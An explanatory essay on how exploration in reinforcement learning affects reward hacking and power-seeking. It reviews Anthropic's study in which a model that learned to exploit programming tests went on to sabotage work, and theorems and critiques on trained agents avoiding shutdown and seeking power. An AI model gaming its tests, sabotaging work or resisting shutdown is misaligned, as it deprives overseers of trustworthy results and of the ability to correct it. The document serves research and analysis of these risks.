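The same limit applies to mistakes in the reward. Suppose a programming test is meant to reward working code but also accepts a program that prints the expected outputs. The flaw has no effect on training until the model produces such a program.

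If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a loophole in the reward with each answer, it will never find the loophole in 45% of training runs with 8,000 answers, but it will find it in nearly all runs with 100,000. A model that shows no sign of cheating after a short run may therefore have trained on a badly flawed reward, and it could learn to cheat in a longer run or one with better exploration.

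A model can quickly learn to exploit a loophole once it finds one. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, the answer that exploits the loophole may be the only success in its group of eight. That answer then gets an advantage of 2.65, while each honest attempt gets −0.38. Developers most want exploration to succeed on hard problems, but those are also the problems where the fewest honest answers earn reward alongside the loophole.

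Developers can look for loopholes before training by sampling many answers from the starting model. If they check 30,000 answers and find no cheating, they can be about 95% confident that the model cheats on fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. The results on combining skills make this less reassuring, because practice on other problems might make a rare exploit more common. A model that already knows every step of an exploit may need only a little training to combine them.

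In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens after a model learns to exploit its reward. They told the model about ways to cheat, through extra training documents or the prompt, instead of waiting for it to discover them. They then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage work and cooperating with people who had harmful aims.

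In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute, outside a company's own training systems. As the title indicates, they saw some of the same effect.

The Anthropic experiment shows how serious the consequences can be after a model finds a loophole. It doesn't measure how often a model would find one unaided, because the model had help.

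### Exploring motives

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that the wider misbehaviour depended on how the training prompts described cheating. When the prompts presented it as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not misbehave more generally. The checker gave the same rewards in both cases, so what the model learned depended on the prompts as well as the rewards.

One explanation is that a model explores motives as well as actions. A motive here is an internal feature that influences the model's choices across many situations, and it need not involve feelings. For example, two answers might contain the same program that prints the expected outputs, but in one the model treats the test as broken and looks for a way to complete the task, while in the other it treats the test as an opportunity to cheat. A checker that only runs the program gives both answers the same score.

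The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same amount, so their ratio stays as it was in the starting model. If nine in ten exploits come with the first kind of reasoning before training, nine in ten will afterward, and changing the reward for the program won't alter that. Real training can drift from this ratio by chance, and the reward doesn't correct the drift.

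Developers might therefore want to influence which motives a model explores. They could use prompts that describe the task differently, or discard answers whose reasoning they don't want to reinforce. Because the model can still earn a high reward under these restrictions, training puts less pressure on it to get around them. Developers may have to do this deliberately, since a company that only wants high scores has little reason to care how the model reached them.

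The idea is still largely untested. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what causes its behaviour, and it could learn to give good reasons for bad actions. Changing a prompt can also change which actions a model tries, so the existing experiments don't clearly separate the effect of motives from that of actions. More generally, a model might influence its own training by avoiding some actions.

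## Whether better exploration makes power-seeking more likely

Better exploration helps a model find good solutions and loopholes alike. Turner and Tadepalli predict a more serious effect: once reinforcement learning is good enough, it will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. Their argument has five steps, and some have much better support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
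| Better learning algorithms explore more | A comparison of DQN with Go-Explore, extended to other algorithms as speculation |
| A learner that explores more is more retargetable | A proof for the five-action learner and a semi-formal argument for *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| A retargetable process favours the larger set of outcomes under most settings | A proof (Theorem 3.6) |
| Reaching the larger set usually requires staying active and keeping options open | Proofs for some simple environments, extended to the real world by analogy |
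| Different rewards give trained agents different goals, which they pursue in the real world | Speculation, which the paper labels as such |

If any of these steps fails, the argument fails too, although trained agents might still seek power for other reasons.

### From exploration to retargetability

The comparison of DQN with Go-Explore uses a game in which an agent can score well only by reaching distant items. In other settings, an algorithm can get better results while exploring less. For example, after reinforcement learning, most of the language models that Wu and colleagues tested were more reliable on a single attempt but solved fewer questions over thousands of attempts.

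More exploration also doesn't guarantee more retargetability. It lets more of the reward function affect training, but the agent still has to learn from what it finds. In the corrected three-room example, finding more kinds of item only strengthens the agent's tendency to leave if it has to choose between items.

A proof of retargetability would not show whether the reward makes any difference, as with the random Pac-Man agent. If a training process produced agents that resist shutdown under every reward, the counting theorem's prediction would be correct, but the designer could not prevent the resistance by changing the reward. If the process responded to the reward and 99% of reward settings led to resistance, the designer could look for a setting in the other 1%. The theorem applies to both processes, so a designer can't use it to find out which one they have.

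### What the theorems mean by power

The earlier theorems by Turner and colleagues use a precise definition of power, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out before criticising it:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because power should reflect what the agent can still bring about. E is an average over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

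For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent on a frozen "game over" screen gets that screen's reward forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there will choose the best one. Its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers. With nine such states, its power is 0.9.

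In this sense, an agent has power if it could do well under many different reward functions. The formula has no term for people or control over them. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and Tadepalli agree that some cases are harmless, and give the example of people wanting a robotic mapmaker to keep itself running.

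Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- power would help an agent achieve many different goals;
- many agents would pursue power;
- they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

He illustrates the gap between the first two with money, which would help with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in certain environments, but they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

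Thorstad also reports an objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. Gallow agrees that highly intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close off options, because it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that prefers to keep its options open also need not try to make them as secure as possible.

A defender of the theorems can reply that the theorems describe agents that maximise a single reward function. Such an agent gives no weight to other people's welfare unless the reward function does, so it could do great harm to others for even a small gain in power. This reply works only if training produces such agents, which the theorems do not show.

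### When more options make a difference

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea without assuming that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time. He considers an agent with randomly generated goals. It might have any goals except complete indifference, and swapping the values of two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals. The agent chooses between positions, each of which gives it access to a set of *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome.

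Tarsney proves that an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is certain to choose the position with the larger set, and would accept some risk to reach it. Suppose the best lottery in the smaller set is worth 0.6 to the agent and the best in the larger set is worth 0.8, but a failed attempt to reach the position with the larger set leaves the agent with 0. The agent does better by trying as long as the chance of failure is below 25%.

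Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information does too, because the agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices open some options and close others. We might try to compare them by counting options, as the theorems about rearranged rewards do, but Tarsney gives an example where a larger set has no advantage:

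| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, then right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down and then left gives the same lottery as going up, except with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so going down offers a copy of the upper option plus an extra one. But the agent prefers to go up whenever it values outcome 1 more than outcome 2, and down when the reverse is true. These two cases are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down. This is consistent with the counting theorem, which guarantees only that *at least* as many settings favour the larger set.

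Tarsney also proves that no goal useful to most agents can rank every position an agent might face. In many situations, knowing that power is useful would not help us predict what an agent will do. He argues that prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Power does rank the options in at least one of the choices that matter most for safety, whether to shut down or stay active, if the agent could do nothing while active.

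Gallow has a different objection to results like these. If we define power as the ability to achieve one's goals without cost, it is useful by definition, so proving that it is useful is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that even his simplest results have practical content, because they show when an agent will take risks to gain power and they apply to specific goals such as survival.

### Which rewards to count

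Whether larger sets of outcomes favor staying active depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad shows this by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move around freely but can never leave, and it can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

Suppose a far-sighted agent settles in whichever state has the highest reward. With ten active states and one shutdown state, it stays active in 10 out of 11 cases. If we replace the shutdown state with 90 Dreamland states, the agent goes to Dreamland in 90 out of 100 cases, so the theorem would now predict that most agents go there.

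If this prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, we should not count each state separately. But the original argument about shutdown also relies on counting states separately.

A featurized reward avoids this problem. If a single feature weight covers counting sheep anywhere in Dreamland, and each active state has its own weight, then there are 11 weights to rearrange and the agent again stays active in 10 out of 11 cases. However, the theorem does not determine which features an agent's goals depend on. Thorstad and Gallow both argue that conclusions about power-seeking need substantive assumptions about the agent, and the choice of features is one such assumption.

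Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and rearranging those values tells us little about its behaviour. He imagines being able to help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and valuing these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. This doesn't make him likely to commit a crime, because his values come from his genes and upbringing, which don't assign numbers to actions at random.

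Designers don't choose rewards at random either, but the count might describe what happens when they make mistakes. Suppose designers try to build agents that accept shutdown, and they succeed 95% of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly over an orbit in which 99% of settings favour resisting shutdown, about 5% of their agents will resist. This result depends almost entirely on how often designers make mistakes, which the theorem doesn't cover. Mistakes may also not be spread evenly, since designers are more likely to leave out a feature or get a sign wrong than to shuffle all the rewards.

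### Do agents pursue the reward?

Turner and Tadepalli can draw conclusions about real agents only if the reward also shapes the agent's goals. They think different rewards would train different goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. But Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents will usually not make reward itself their main goal.

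The essay is about *policy-gradient* methods such as PPO, which directly adjust the policy to make rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as recognising it and reaching for it. The robot might later work out that it could press the button itself. But it has never been rewarded for pressing the button, so knowing this gives it no reason to do so.

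Some proofs show that a learning algorithm will eventually find an optimal policy if it explores thoroughly enough. If those proofs applied to real agents, a huge reward on the other side of the world would eventually draw the agent there. Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

A reward that the agent never receives doesn't reinforce any behavior, as the earlier bound also implies. Better exploration makes the robot more likely to press its own button during training. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can predict how pressing the button would affect it.

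None of this rules out power-seeking, because an AI could seek power without seeking reward. A robot that wants rubbish in the bin could still resist shutdown, because it can't tidy up when it is switched off. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope says that an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent unwelcome changes to its values.

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano disagreed with its main claim. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to earn reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should increasingly favour reward-seeking. Steve Byrnes and Richard Ngo put more weight on incomplete exploration, since an agent could come to want the task done before it has encountered enough cases where completing the task and earning reward require different actions.

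How often training includes such cases may therefore determine whether better exploration makes power-seeking more likely. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that if reward and task differ only when the agent seizes control of its reward, it may never discover the difference. But if people rate the agent's answers, it can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which answer they will rate highest. Many language models are in the second situation because they are trained with human ratings or flawed tests.

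The learning algorithm matters too. A planner that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward pursues reward by design. A policy-gradient method can also produce a network that adapts to changes in reward, but a simple network may not. For example, if the left lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the right lever 20% of the time, a simple network that has learned to pull the left one will keep pulling on the left after somebody swaps the levers.

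A network with a memory can learn to detect the swap if its training includes many swaps. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the levers have just been swapped. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four, so after four failures in a row a swap is more likely than not, and the network does better by changing levers. It can do this without further training, so its behaviour follows the reward, unlike the simple network's habit of pulling the left lever.

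Turner now thinks that his theorems suffered from the mistake his essay describes, the 2019 paper more so than the 2022 one. He has written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving them. He still considers the 2022 results informative about agents that choose actions for their outcomes, such as how many diamonds an action will produce.

He has also revised his view of reward. In 2025 he acknowledged he had not realised that a language model, having read so much human writing, can already think about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Training could then reinforce those thoughts, and he thinks experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

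### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give a version of the argument in which the agent need not pursue its training reward. They assume that the agent learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that its behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. They call the set of goals that meet this condition the *training-compatible goal set*, and it can contain many goals.

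They take an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent learns to collect a coin at the end of each level. Its behaviour in training fits both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When earlier researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They rearrange only the rewards of states the agent never visited in training. Training gave the agent no information about those rewards, so they argue that the rearranged goals fit its training equally well.

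Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so staying in a state forever is worth ten times that state's reward, while the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. One goal in the set gives shutdown a reward of 50 and gives four other new states rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The agent could earn at most 40 by staying in one of those four states, so it shuts down. If we swap the 50 with the reward of any one of them, staying in that state is worth 500 and the agent avoids shutdown. There are four such swaps, so at least four fifths of the goals in the orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With n such states, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

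This answers Thorstad's objection better than the argument about designers' mistakes does. Training may have shaped the agent's values in familiar situations, but Krakovna and Kramar rearrange only the values that training did not determine.

In Turner and Tadepalli's argument, an agent seeks power because it has explored enough to find the options that power gives it. In Krakovna and Kramar's, by contrast, many different goals fit the training because the agent never visited some states. If the agent had visited those states during training, the designer could have rewarded it for shutting down there. More exploration could therefore rule out some of the goals that lead to power-seeking, even though it might also make the agent better at avoiding shutdown.

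The proof has a problem when the agent could have reached the new situation during training but never tried to. Moving a large reward there might make an untried action better than the one the agent took. The rearranged goal would then no longer fit the agent's behaviour, unless we judge that behaviour only against the options the agent experienced. The problem doesn't arise in cases like CoinRun, where every training level had the coin in the same place. But exploring those levels more thoroughly would not have helped, because the designer would have needed to add new ones.

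Krakovna and Kramar list several other assumptions they would like to see relaxed. One is that no reward is negative. If every state in the example above, including shutdown, had a reward of −1, the agent would get a total reward of −1 for shutting down and −10 for staying active. Another is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Neural networks generalise from what they have learned, so a network that has learned to accept shutdown in many situations may well accept it in a new one.

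Thorstad expects capable systems with broad training to generalise sensibly. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. But a reply in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained on programming tasks tried to sabotage work after learning to exploit its tests.

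### Testing the prediction

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli explained that training an agent was not yet dangerous because agents could not learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. Better exploration would weaken this safeguard by making such sequences easier to learn.

An agent resisting its designers in this way would not by itself confirm the theorem, which is about how outcomes change across many rearranged rewards. The agent might have resisted because of one particular reward or because of what it learned before reinforcement learning began. To test the theorem, researchers would have to train similar agents on many rearranged versions of a reward and count how many agents sought access or resources their task did not require.
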